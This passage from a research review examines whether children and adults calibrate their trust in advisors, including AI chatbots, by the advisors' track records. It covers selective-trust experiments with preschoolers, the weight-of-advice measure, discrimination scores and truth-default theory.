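# Do people judge AI advisors by their track record without being asked to?

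## What it means to calibrate trust in an advisor

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person believes or follows an advisor and how often that advisor is right. Researchers have studied it in operators of automated machinery, in young children learning words from adults, and more recently in people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI). Calibration is difficult when, for example, a user asks the same chatbot whether a sentence needs a comma, whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets, and whether a local bylaw lets her keep hens. All three answers are in the same fluent, confident prose, so if the one about the bylaw is wrong, nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the others.

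Unless she looks everything up, her best guide is the chatbot's track record, meaning the past answers she could tell were right or wrong. She knows enough grammar to have caught some of its mistakes or noticed that it made few. She has no such record for bylaws, and because a chatbot's accuracy varies by topic, she can infer little about its accuracy on hens from its accuracy on commas. Researchers disagree about whether people use a track record unprompted or only once someone has asked them how good the advisor is.

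### Belief and behaviour

In this report, trust means a person's belief about how likely an advisor is to be right. Reliance means what the person then does with the advice, such as following it, blending it with their own view, or ignoring it. Everyday speech uses "trust" for both, though the two can differ. Other writers define trust more broadly. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, adopt a common definition by Lee and See, who describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when things are uncertain and one could get hurt. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, separate trust in what someone knows from interpersonal trust, which is closer to liking a person and doesn't require thinking they are well informed.

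Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Belief and behaviour can also differ when nobody is forced to rely on the system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. In one group, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, it still persuaded 61% of them. Yet in a final survey, this group rated how often the chatbot had been wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

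The design probably accounts for some of that gap. The researchers picked a fifth question on which each student had little confidence, and they estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. Still, anyone who looked only at the survey would conclude that the students had recognized the chatbot as unreliable, when most of them chose as if they had not.

Trust and reliance are calibrated when they match how reliable the advisor is, whether they are high or low. A person who expects an advisor to be right 60% of the time is well calibrated if that is its true accuracy, but badly calibrated if its true accuracy is 95%. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026; XAI means explainable AI) notes that many studies measure trust with one overall rating, which cannot be used to determine whether the trust fits the system.

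The automation research where the idea of calibrated trust began has a stricter requirement. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is considered warranted there only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who believes an accurate chatbot because it is polite has the right level of trust by luck, and would believe a polite, inaccurate one just as readily. Researchers therefore usually test calibration by varying the advisor's accuracy and checking whether reliance changes with it.

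### Prompted and spontaneous use

When a person brings a track record to bear on an answer and nothing in the situation has called for it, that is spontaneous use. Prompted use comes after a question, a warning or a display has drawn attention to accuracy. (The term has nothing to do here with the text that people type into a chatbot.)

People can be prompted to different degrees to judge an advisor. With no prompting, the user simply reads the chatbot's answer about hens and moves on. With some prompting, someone asks her about the claim, perhaps "Is that really what the bylaw says?" She then reconsiders the answer and may spot a mistake, but she hasn't been prompted to judge the chatbot. With the most prompting, someone asks her about the advisor, "Is it any good on local law?" This question draws her attention to the advisor's accuracy, so she doesn't have to think of considering it herself.

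Few experiments leave participants entirely unprompted. In the study by Jones and colleagues, for example, the instructions warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically, so their responses to the chatbot's record were not entirely spontaneous.

### The selective trust task

Much of the evidence about children comes from an experiment that Koenig, Clément and Harris reported in *Trust in Testimony* (2004), and from its many variants. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes a version of it step by step.

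A child of three or four watches a film of two women at a table, similar in age and looks but wearing different colours. A man puts down a familiar object, such as a brush, and asks each woman to name it. One calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. The experimenter stops the film, repeats both answers and asks the child what the object is called. The same happens with three more familiar objects. In the simplest version, one woman names all four correctly and the other gets all four wrong.

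The child then sees objects that preschoolers are unlikely to know the names of, such as a sprinkler head. Before either woman speaks, the child is asked which of the two they would like to ask (the ask question). The film resumes, one woman calls the object a "toma" and the other a "danu", and the experimenter asks what the child thinks it is (the endorse question). Pasquini and colleagues also ask an explicit judgment question, "Which person was not very good at answering these questions?", once right after the familiar objects and again at the end. Guessing between the two women gives 50%, so the researchers look for scores reliably above that.

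The three questions measure slightly different things. Sobel and Finiasz, who reviewed 63 papers that used one or more of them, take the endorse question to be about which word to accept now. The ask question, which Koenig and Harris added in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), draws on the child's understanding of who knows what. In an explicit judgment, the child evaluates the person and might use that evaluation in later encounters. Many researchers have treated this question as only a memory check, and some have dropped the children who failed it.

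The endorse question is about the claim, while the explicit judgment question is about the advisor. If the explicit judgment question comes first, a child who has just said that the woman in pink was better may pick her word simply to avoid self-contradiction. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, considered it conceivable that preschoolers show selective trust only when they get such cues. In their second experiment, they held the explicit judgment questions back until the end of the last session, four days or a week later, and the children still favoured the accurate woman. This change removed the strongest prompt, but some prompting remained because the children still got the ask question, and an adult who invites a child to choose between two advisors has already hinted that the choice matters.

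Pasquini and colleagues also ran versions in which the more accurate woman was right 75% of the time, or the less accurate one was right 25% of the time. Few real informants are always right or always wrong, and these mixed records help show whether children track how often someone makes mistakes or distrust anyone who makes even one.

The child already knows what a brush is, and so can judge whether each woman is right without ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after a decision. The user with the hens asked because she did not know the answer, so she cannot judge the advice without such help.

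### The judge-advisor task

Research on adults relies on a different design, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice and answers again. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, a 2025 experiment, participants looked at a photograph of a face and typed in an estimate of some quality, such as the person's age. With the photograph still on screen, they saw their estimate again, received the advice and were invited to revise their answer. They did this for 24 faces, then repeated the same 24 for a different quality.

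The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Say a judge first guesses 40, is advised 60, and settles on 55. The judge has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1, and averaging the two answers gives 0.5. The formula can't be used when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (2012), an experiment on advice-taking in patients with schizophrenia, had to leave out 2.33% of answers for this reason. The formula also assumes that the final answer lies somewhere between the first answer and the advice.

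*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Reliance therefore rose with the advisor's apparent quality, though not by much. But in most of these experiments, participants learned about quality from a label such as "expert" or "novice". This is a clear case of prompted use, so the results don't show whether the same people would have worked out the difference from a run of right and wrong answers.

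An average weight can also mislead because different behaviors can produce the same mean. Typical studies report a mean of about 0.3, which could come from people moving partway toward the advice on each trial. Love and colleagues point out that someone who keeps their initial estimate on 70% of trials and fully adopts the advice on the other 30% also averages 0.3.

When people choose between options instead of giving numbers, researchers have no distance between answers to measure, so they count how often people agree with the advice or switch to it. They still need each person's initial answer, because without it they cannot tell someone the advice persuaded from someone who already held that view. This is a large part of why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed have people answer before they see the advice.

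### Discrimination

Agreement and switching rates don't measure what matters most to users, which is whether they follow right advice and not wrong advice. Discrimination measures this as how often people follow right advice minus how often they follow wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice when they could have done better without it.

Someone who follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time has a score of 10 points, the difference between the two rates. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lower the rates to 70% and 60%. The person would then rely on the advisor much less but be no better at telling right advice from wrong, so the score would still be 10. Information specific to the wrong answers might leave the first rate at 90% and cut the second to 40%, which would raise the score to 50.

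The last two columns below add the assumption that the advisor is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, where rejecting its answer means choosing the other one.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination | Average reliance | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 88% | 76% |
| After a general warning | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 68% | 64% |
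| After specific information | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 80% | 84% |

The warning makes this person worse off. It reduces overreliance somewhat, but the person loses more right answers by rejecting right advice than they gain by rejecting wrong advice, because right advice is four times as common. Average reliance doesn't show this, since somebody who followed 80% of all advice, whether right or wrong, would have the same average as the person in the bottom row but a discrimination score of zero. An accurate overall belief isn't enough either. A user may know that her chatbot is right four times in five and still have no idea which answers are wrong.

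*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation using signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. It reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Subtracting the 20% of wrong answers they adopted from the 34% of right ones gives a discrimination of 14 points. These people were, if anything, too reluctant to take advice, so poor discrimination does not always go with overreliance.

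Their index of discrimination, d′, converts each percentage to a position on the bell curve before subtracting, so gaps near the extremes count for more. The gap between 90% and 80% comes out at 0.44, and the gap between 70% and 60% at 0.27. The general warning slightly harms discrimination when measured by d′, but not when measured by plain subtraction. Subtraction is easier to read, and both measures lead to the same conclusion about the specific information.

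### Where the accounts part

There are three main views of what the user does with her three answers. One is that people track accuracy without being asked, from early childhood on, and a question about the advisor only brings out what they already know. In Sobel and Finiasz's version of this view, children treat what others tell them as data they can check.

Others hold that people believe first and evaluate only when something prompts them to. Jaswal and colleagues argued in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010) that three-year-olds are biased towards trusting what people tell them. Levine's truth-default theory makes a similar claim about adults, and in IAI's *When to believe lies* he adds that people believe more often than they doubt even after a warning that someone may be lying to them. If this is right, asking people about an advisor's accuracy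 should make a large difference to whether they judge it by its track record, though asking may not be enough.

A third possibility is that people judge the advisor but form one general impression and apply it to every topic. The user's good experience with its advice on commas would then raise her confidence in its advice on the hens, even though she has no grounds for that confidence.

Jones and colleagues suggest that the real obstacle may be missing feedback, which is compatible with any of the three. Their participants came to rely more on a helpful chatbot than on an unhelpful one only when they learned the correct answers. Outside the laboratory, such feedback often comes late or never, or is mixed up with the effects of other causes. If the user feels dizzy a week after taking the cold remedy, the cause could be the remedy, the tablets or the cold itself.

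## The view that learners track accuracy without being asked

Communication lasts only if listeners gain from it more often than they lose. If they believed everything, speakers with something to gain from lying would lie until listening was no longer worthwhile. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people must therefore have ways of filtering what others tell them, which they called epistemic vigilance. A listener can check a claim against what she already believes and judge whether the speaker is competent and honest. People can be vigilant and still trust others a good deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still keep some watch on where everyone is going.

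David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir reached a similar conclusion in 2013 without assuming a special defence against liars. They argue that children reason about testimony much as they reason about other evidence, treating what someone says as data about both the world and the speaker. A child who knows what a spoon is and hears a woman call it a duck learns something about how well the woman names things, and can use it the next time the woman names something. On either account, the child can do this without being asked how accurate the woman is.

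### What three- and four-year-olds keep track of

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris found that three- and four-year-olds could tell which of two people had named familiar objects correctly. Children who identified the accurate person in both of two tasks then preferred her names for unfamiliar objects. Koenig and Harris then tested 119 children in three experiments for *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. Four-year-olds predicted which informant would be right in future, asked her for new names and accepted them. Three-year-olds did none of this when one informant was accurate and the other inaccurate, but they did favour someone who knew the names of things over someone who did not.

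Perhaps the three-year-olds had just lost track of which woman was which. Pasquini and colleagues made the women easier to keep track of by keeping each one in the same place, referring to her by the colour of her shirt and having her name four familiar objects instead of three. Three-year-olds now favoured the accurate woman too. Eighteen children who failed every question on a test of whether they understood how someone can come to hold a false belief still did better than chance, so they didn't need that understanding to favour her.

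The same researchers varied how accurate the women were in two experiments, one with 41 children and the other with 57. The table shows how often the children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave to a new object.

| Accuracy of the two women | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% v 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% v 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% v 0% (first experiment) | 50% (chance) | 80% |
| 75% v 0% (second experiment) | 55% (chance) | 69% |
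| 75% v 25% | 51% (chance) | 62% |

A child could choose well in some of these pairings by following a simple rule. If she trusted anyone who had been right at least once, she would choose well at 75% v 0% but not at 100% v 25%, where both women qualify. If she trusted only people who had never been wrong, she would choose well at 100% v 25% but not at 75% v 0%. Three-year-olds' choices fit the second rule, because they favoured the more accurate woman only when she had never been wrong. Pasquini and colleagues infer that three-year-olds trust everyone at first and stop trusting a person after a single error.

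Four-year-olds accepted the more accurate woman's names in every pairing. In the first experiment, they could have done this by trusting people who were always right and distrusting people who were always wrong. Neither rule works when one woman is right 75% of the time and the other 25%, so the children who favoured the more accurate woman in that pairing must have kept some sort of count of right or wrong answers.

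I put more weight on the four-year-olds' counting than on the three-year-olds' single-error rule, because a child who chooses at random may distrust both women or may be unable to tell them apart.

Some three-year-olds protested that neither woman was very good. But in the second experiment, when the experimenter asked about each woman separately in the 75% v 25% pairing, three-year-olds called the one with a single error "good" 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as four-year-olds did. They also identified the better woman more often than chance, yet accepted her names only 51% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their account can't explain this. These children may have known who was better without using that knowledge to decide whose names to accept.

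The four-year-olds' counting also has limits. When one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, they accepted the more accurate woman's names slightly more often than chance, but chose to ask her for a name only about as often as chance (53%). It is also unclear whether they tracked the number of errors or the proportion, because each woman named four objects, so the one with fewer errors always had the higher accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing someone who is right four times out of eight with someone who is wrong four times out of four. A child who counts errors would trust them equally, while a child who tracks proportions would prefer the one who is right half the time. Calibration requires proportions, because a child who only counted errors would end up distrusting the people she talked to most.

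### When errors outweigh other reasons to trust

Children have many reasons to trust someone besides accuracy, and familiarity is one of the strongest. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) showed 61 children aged three to five films of a teacher from their own preschool and a teacher they didn't know. At first, children of every age preferred to ask their own teacher about new objects and to accept her answers. They then watched one teacher name four familiar objects correctly while the other got all four wrong.

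Three-year-olds kept preferring their own teacher almost regardless of how accurate she had been. Four-year-olds preferred her more strongly if she had been right and lost their preference if she had been wrong, and errors damaged five-year-olds' trust in her even more. In the experiment with three- and four-year-olds, every child named all four familiar objects correctly, including the children whose own teacher had just misnamed them. So the three-year-olds rejected each of her errors and still trusted her about the next object. Evidently, a learner can notice that a claim is false without thinking less of the person who made it.

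By the age of four, children give more weight to a speaker's accuracy than to their accent. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) had 72 four-year-olds watch a speaker with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. The children accepted names from whichever speaker had been more accurate, even when one had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%.

Children of about this age also consider how an informant got the right answer. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, both informants answered correctly, but one had always relied on help from someone else. Four- and five-year-olds preferred to ask the one who had answered without help, and in a further study four-year-olds were more likely to believe her. Three-year-olds had no such preference about whom to ask. Since the two informants were equally accurate, the older children must have used the answers as evidence of what each person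 knew, rather than just counting how many were right. This is what we would expect from Sobel and Kushnir's account.

### Attention or judgment

Children could produce the same results without judging anyone. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed that they simply pay more attention to the accurate speaker, and so learn more of her new words. Her words match what they see, as when she says "apple" while they are looking at an apple, whereas the other speaker's words keep clashing with what they see. On the rival trait account, children judge each speaker, for example as "good at naming things", and use that judgment to decide whom to believe.

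Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, separated the two by reversing the usual order of events. Forty-two five-year-olds watched two unfamiliar women point to different objects, each claiming hers was the "Mido". The experimenter checked that the children remembered who had said what, then left the room on a pretext. While she was away, one woman named four familiar things correctly and the other named them incorrectly. The experimenter then came back and asked the children which object was the Mido.

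By then the children had already heard both claims, with no reason to attend to one woman more than the other. Even so, 29 of the 42 chose the object that the accurate woman had pointed to. When the experimenter rearranged the objects and removed the women's pictures, 31 did. The children who passed the original test had looked at each woman for about 28 seconds while she named the familiar things, so there was no sign that they had attended more to the accurate one.

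This is also good evidence that children use accuracy spontaneously, because the experimenter didn't ask which woman was better until after they had chosen. When asked to explain their choice, 17 children mentioned how well the women had named things, and 16 of those had chosen the accurate woman's object. The other 25 split almost evenly. Yet 40 of the 42 could say which woman was better when asked, so at least 11 knew who was better but had not chosen her object.

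*The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* (Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues, 2024) also tested younger children, using eye-tracking. Two speakers named familiar things, one accurately and one inaccurately, and then each used the word "toma" for a different plush toy. A man's voice asked, "Where is the toma?" On other trials it asked for the "blicket", a word the children had never heard. A child who believes the accurate speaker should look at the toy she named when asked for the "toma" and, by elimination, at the other toy when asked for the "blicket".

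Five-year-olds did both. When they later had to pick a toy, 26 of 36 chose the accurate speaker's toy as the toma, and only 10 chose it as the blicket. While learning the word, they had watched the accurate speaker no longer than the inaccurate one, and how long they watched her did not predict whom they believed. Gaze is only a rough guide to what a child takes in, so these data alone would not rule out the attention account. Schütte and colleagues' reversed order is harder to reconcile with that account.

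The 32 two-year-olds showed no preference for the accurate speaker's toy, either in where they looked or in which toy they chose by hand. Doubling the number of times each speaker said "toma" made no difference in another group of 36. Schmid and colleagues then had the speakers teach different words for the different toys, so that the children no longer had to decide whom to believe. Two-year-olds now looked at the correct toy for both words, whichever speaker had taught them, although their choices by hand remained at chance. They could apparently learn a new word from a film but not use a speaker's record to choose between conflicting claims. These results do not support the idea that children track informants' accuracy as soon as they begin to talk, although an evolved capacity for vigilance could still take years to mature.

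### Confidence and self-knowledge

Advisors differ in how often they are right and in how sure they sound. Someone who says "I'm just guessing" and is then wrong has still described her own knowledge correctly. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues studied whether people give her credit for this. They use "calibration" or "self-knowledge" to mean the match between an informant's confidence and her knowledge. The second term avoids confusion with the calibration of a listener's trust.

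Their mathematical model describes what an ideal learner would infer. Each informant is either generally knowledgeable (G = 1) or not (G = 0), and either has self-knowledge (S = 1) or lacks it (S = 0). A generally knowledgeable informant is more likely to know any particular fact. If she knows it, she reports it correctly apart from rare slips, and if she doesn't, she has a 50% chance of being right. With self-knowledge, she says she is sure when she knows and that she is guessing when she doesn't, again with rare slips. Without it, her confidence is as random as a coin toss. The learner combines the informant's claims, her stated confidence and the physical evidence, together written D, using Bayes' rule:

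P(G, S | D) ∝ P(G) × P(S) × P(D | G, S)

After the learner sees the evidence, her confidence in a belief about the informant is proportional to her initial confidence in it, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true.

A simplified example shows why confident errors are so damaging. Suppose that 160 of 200 informants have self-knowledge, that each informant has an even chance of knowing the answer to a question, and that nobody makes slips. Of the 160 with self-knowledge, 80 don't know the answer and say they are guessing, and 40 of them guess wrong. Of the 40 without self-knowledge, 20 don't know the answer and 10 of them get it wrong, five while claiming to be sure and five while claiming to guess. All five informants who were confidently wrong lack self-knowledge. Of the 45 who were wrong but said they were guessing, 40 (89%) have self-knowledge, compared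 with 80% of all the informants, so an admitted wrong guess slightly improves the learner's opinion of the informant's self-knowledge.

Gelpí and colleagues tested this with a machine that played music when someone put the right block on it. An informant told 296 adults which of two blocks worked better, saying either that she knew or that she was guessing. She left, and an assistant tried both blocks. In one version, the block she recommended failed all six times and the other worked every time. The informant then returned and said she was sure which of two new blocks worked better. Adults were less likely to follow her if she had been confidently wrong than if she had guessed wrong. When the evidence against her was weaker, with the recommended block working on two of six tries and the other on two of three, her earlier confidence made no clear difference.

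The researchers compared the full model with versions that left out general knowledge, self-knowledge or both. The full model fitted these adults' ratings far better than the others, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It also predicted the ratings of 277 other adults without refitting, so adults appear to track both how often informants are right and how well their confidence predicts their accuracy.

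Children's results were less clear-cut. Among 118 three-year-olds, those who saw the machine's behavior contradict the informant's original recommendation followed that recommendation only 19% of the time. But they followed her next recommendation about 80% of the time, close to the 85% among children who had seen no contradiction. Like the three-year-olds with the familiar teacher, they rejected the claim and kept trusting the person. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children of this age distrust anyone who errs once. Unlike the children in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, though, they had no better informant to turn to, and they were learning about an unfamiliar machine rather than hearing someone misname a familiar object such as a spoon.

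The version of the model with general knowledge but no self-knowledge best fitted the four-year-olds in an earlier experiment by Bridgers and colleagues. They became warier of an informant who had been wrong, whether or not she had been sure of herself. But this version fitted only slightly better than the full model, and a new experiment with 145 four-year-olds didn't reproduce the pattern. In the new experiment, the simplest version, with neither general knowledge nor self-knowledge, fitted best. Both informants in the main condition had been equally wrong, so the children could not use past accuracy to choose between them. One informant had admitted she was guessing. Adults in a similar task preferred the informant who did this, but the four-year-olds chose at chance. A young child may therefore lose less trust than an adult in an advisor who is often wrong and always confident.

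### When informants contradict each other

Most of these experiments pair an accurate informant with an inaccurate one, which may help children notice accuracy. If one woman says "spoon" and the other says "duck", the disagreement itself draws attention to who is right. Children who seem to monitor informants unprompted might be responding to a contrast they seldom meet elsewhere.

Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2008), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, tested 131 three- and four-year-olds and left the explicit judgment questions until the end. Some children saw the usual pair, in which one woman named familiar objects correctly and the other named them wrongly. Others saw one woman name everything correctly while the other made only neutral remarks, such as "Let me take a look at that". A third group saw one woman name everything wrongly while the other made only neutral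 remarks.

Four-year-olds preferred the accurate woman to the neutral one, and the neutral one to the inaccurate one. Three-year-olds avoided the inaccurate woman but did not reliably prefer the accurate woman to the neutral one, as if they took accuracy for granted and noticed only errors. The evidence for this age difference is only suggestive, because the test for it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

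The preference for a neutral woman over an inaccurate one is the stronger evidence that children track accuracy. Children of both ages chose the neutral woman, who had offered no names, over the inaccurate woman, who had offered wrong ones, so they had noticed the errors without anyone there to point them out. The preference for an accurate woman over a neutral one is weaker evidence, because children might have preferred the accurate woman merely for showing that she knew some names.

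The errors were still obvious ones that few adults would make, like calling a spoon a duck. The two women also disagreed about the new objects, so the children had to choose between them. Schmid and colleagues note that preschoolers are much less selective when only one person tells them something.

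## The view that people trust by default until something prompts doubt

A child who hears only one speaker has no other answer to compare with that speaker's. Most chatbot users are in the same position, since they type a question and get one reply. Those who think that people believe first and evaluate later see learning from a single informant as the ordinary case, unlike experiments with two informants who disagree.

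### Why belief might come first

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the classic defence of trust in testimony in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He argued that nature gives people matching dispositions to say what they believe and to believe what they are told. David Hume had held that people believe testimony because experience has taught them that it is usually true. Reid replied that, if so, small children would believe testimony least, because they have the least experience, and would believe it more as they got older. He observed instead that children believe most readily and learn from experience to be more cautious. He added that someone who believed nothing until she had examined it would find reasons to believe only a tiny part of what she hears.

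According to Levine's truth-default theory, adults usually believe what they are told without considering whether it is honest. They consider it only when something prompts them to, such as an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this serves people well because most speakers are honest most of the time. If 95 of every 100 statements are true, a listener who believes them all judges 95 correctly, compared with 60 for a listener who inspects each one for signs of lying and classifies 60% of them correctly.

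The theory is about lies, but its list of triggers could also explain why users might not notice a chatbot's mistakes. A mistaken chatbot usually has no visible motive to mislead, doesn't seem nervous, and gives a coherent answer. The remaining triggers are a conflict with what the user already knows and a warning from somebody else. The user who asked about keeping hens doesn't know the bylaw, so only a warning could help her.

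### Believing an adult who is always wrong

Jaswal and colleagues attribute a "specific, highly robust bias" to three-year-olds, based on a game with stickers. An adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups. She told some children it was under the other cup. For the rest, she said nothing and put an arrow on the wrong cup. Each child looked under one cup and could keep the sticker if it was there. They played eight rounds, with new colours each time.

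The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told* describes an experiment in which children repeatedly searched for a sticker in one of two cups. An adult misled some of them by telling them the wrong cup, and others saw an arrow pointing to it. Every child chose the wrong cup at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to choose the other cup, but nine of the 16 who heard the adult's claim never found a sticker. In a second experiment, children who could both see and hear the speaker were more likely to be misled than children who could only hear her.

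Missing feedback cannot explain this result, because the children found an empty cup after every wrong choice. An inability to learn that a signal is misleading cannot explain it either, because the arrow group learned this. But the result comes from only 16 children, seven of whom found at least one sticker.

Disbelief may take an effort that some young children can't manage. *Can't stop believing* (2014) found that children who believed what they were told, even when they had seen otherwise, had more trouble holding back a dominant response than children who went by what they had seen. This fits the idea that children believe automatically and have to suppress that belief in order to doubt.

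Another possibility is that children sometimes go along with a claim they don't believe. *Why Children Are Not Always Epistemically Vigilant* argues that they may use information from people who have been wrong because it serves goals other than finding out the truth. *The Quest for Truth* provides some evidence of this. Among children who tested an adult's surprising claim and discovered that it was false, 29% with one kind of experimenter and 43% with another still endorsed it. Politeness is a less convincing explanation of the sticker game, in which children lost a sticker every time they agreed with the adult.

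### When nobody contradicts the informant

*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* points out that if children believed everything unconditionally, they would have no way to decide whom to believe when two people disagreed. Children can decide, so their trust is not unconditional. They could still trust by default, though, because the disagreement itself may be what prompts their doubt. To test this, researchers have to study children who hear from only one person.

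*In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2014) reports three experiments with 182 three- and four-year-olds. In the first two, someone who had previously been wrong named an object, and nobody offered a different name. The children systematically accepted the name she gave. Vanderbilt and colleagues do not attribute this to ignorance, since children of this age can use past accuracy to work out which of two informants is more reliable.

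The third experiment added a neutral informant, who had no history of being right or wrong. When both informants named the object, children accepted the name the neutral one gave. When the neutral informant was available but didn't volunteer a name, children accepted the inaccurate informant's name instead of asking. The inaccurate informant's record was equally poor in both cases, so children's choices depended on whether they heard an alternative without having to ask for it. An adult using a chatbot is usually in the second situation. She could check a bylaw on the council's website, for example, but she would have to look it up.

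These children might have thought a doubtful name was better than none, which would be sensible when a wrong name does no harm. *Young children's reliance on information from inaccurate informants* (Kim, Paulus and Kalish, 2017) reports three studies in which children were as likely to extend a name to new objects when it came from a previously inaccurate speaker as when it came from an accurate one. They also expected other people to share the name, so they seem to have taken it for a real word rather than one speaker's peculiarity. According to Kim and colleagues, children rejected a name only when there was clear evidence that it was wrong, for example when something had blocked the speaker's view.

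A child can also remember a name without accepting it. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, 2026) reports that 24 children aged four to seven retained new names for unfamiliar objects from accurate and inaccurate speakers alike, though a sample this small could have missed a modest difference. It also describes a 2009 experiment by Sabbagh and Shafman in which a knowledgeable or an ignorant speaker taught four- and five-year-olds new words. The children could recall which object the speaker had *said* was the "modi", whichever speaker had taught them. But when asked which object *is called* a "modi", they tended to choose the one that the knowledgeable speaker had named. Memory tests alone may therefore make children look more trusting than they are.

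An informant can also contradict the child's own earlier answer. Li and Yow (2017), in *I’m Better than You at Labeling!*, showed 60 three- and four-year-olds pictures of hybrid objects, such as a key that looked a little like a spoon. Each child first said what the object was. A woman who had earlier named familiar things either correctly or incorrectly then called it by the other name, and the experimenter asked the child again. Children gave up their answer on an average of 3.6 out of four trials if the woman had been accurate and 1.3 if she had not. No second informant was present, and nobody asked the children how good she was until the end.

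Yet when the experimenter showed a new object and asked whether the woman would be a good person to ask about it, 73% of the children who had seen her get everything wrong said yes, compared with 90% of those who had seen her get everything right. That difference could be due to chance. Children who had just rejected her answers because of her record would apparently still have asked her about something new.

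Li and Yow's result matters for research on adults too. Most experiments on AI advice first ask people for their own answer, which gives them a reason to doubt advice that contradicts it. Someone who asks a chatbot because she has no idea of the answer lacks that reason, so these experiments may make people look more vigilant than they are in everyday use.

Older children seem to need less prompting to doubt. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, researchers recorded whether children left their classroom with a strange woman who had given them accurate or inaccurate information. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% left with her if she had been accurate and 57% if she had not, not a reliable difference. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% left with the accurate woman and only one child left with the inaccurate one. Each group had only about 15 children,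 and going off with a stranger involves more than believing her, but a single adult's errors evidently influenced children of this age. Ronfard and Lane (2016), in *Preschoolers Continually Adjust Their Trust*, also followed children's trust in one informant and report that it kept changing as they learned more about her accuracy.

### Toddlers who seem more selective than preschoolers

If belief comes first and doubt develops later, the youngest children should be the least selective. Some experiments show the reverse. In *Eighteen-month-olds selectively generalize words from accurate speakers to novel contexts* (Luchkina, Sobel and Morgan, 2018), toddlers heard one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. One of the two speakers then taught them names for two new objects. When an unfamiliar voice later said one of these names, only toddlers taught by the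 accurate speaker looked at the right object more often than chance.

Luchkina and colleagues tested whether toddlers simply link an accurate speaker with the comfortable experience of hearing the right word. They had both speakers ask questions about the familiar objects instead of making statements, with one speaker using the right names and the other the wrong ones. This time, toddlers did no better than chance with either speaker. Hearing correct words was not enough, so the toddlers may have been responding to whether someone had made a true claim.

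Henderson, Graham and Schell (2015), in *24-Month-Olds’ Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon*, also found that two-year-olds did not learn new words from someone who had called a spoon a "brush". But the two-year-olds whom Schmid and colleagues tested with eye-tracking learned words from accurate and inaccurate speakers alike, provided the speakers didn't contradict each other. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Perhaps toddlers don't judge the speaker at all, and hearing an adult misname a spoon just confuses them and disrupts their learning. In that case, the toddlers' results would be weak evidence about trust, and the sticker game would remain the better test of it. But that explanation doesn't easily account for the toddlers who heard questions.

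### Trusting a speaker with no record

In all these experiments, the child knew enough to catch the informant's errors. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, studied what children do when they don't. They introduced 115 children, aged about four to eleven, to a rabbit and a cow who explained made-up words. One animal always said something like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which must be true but doesn't help. The other gave informative explanations that might be false, such as "a dibleur is a bird".

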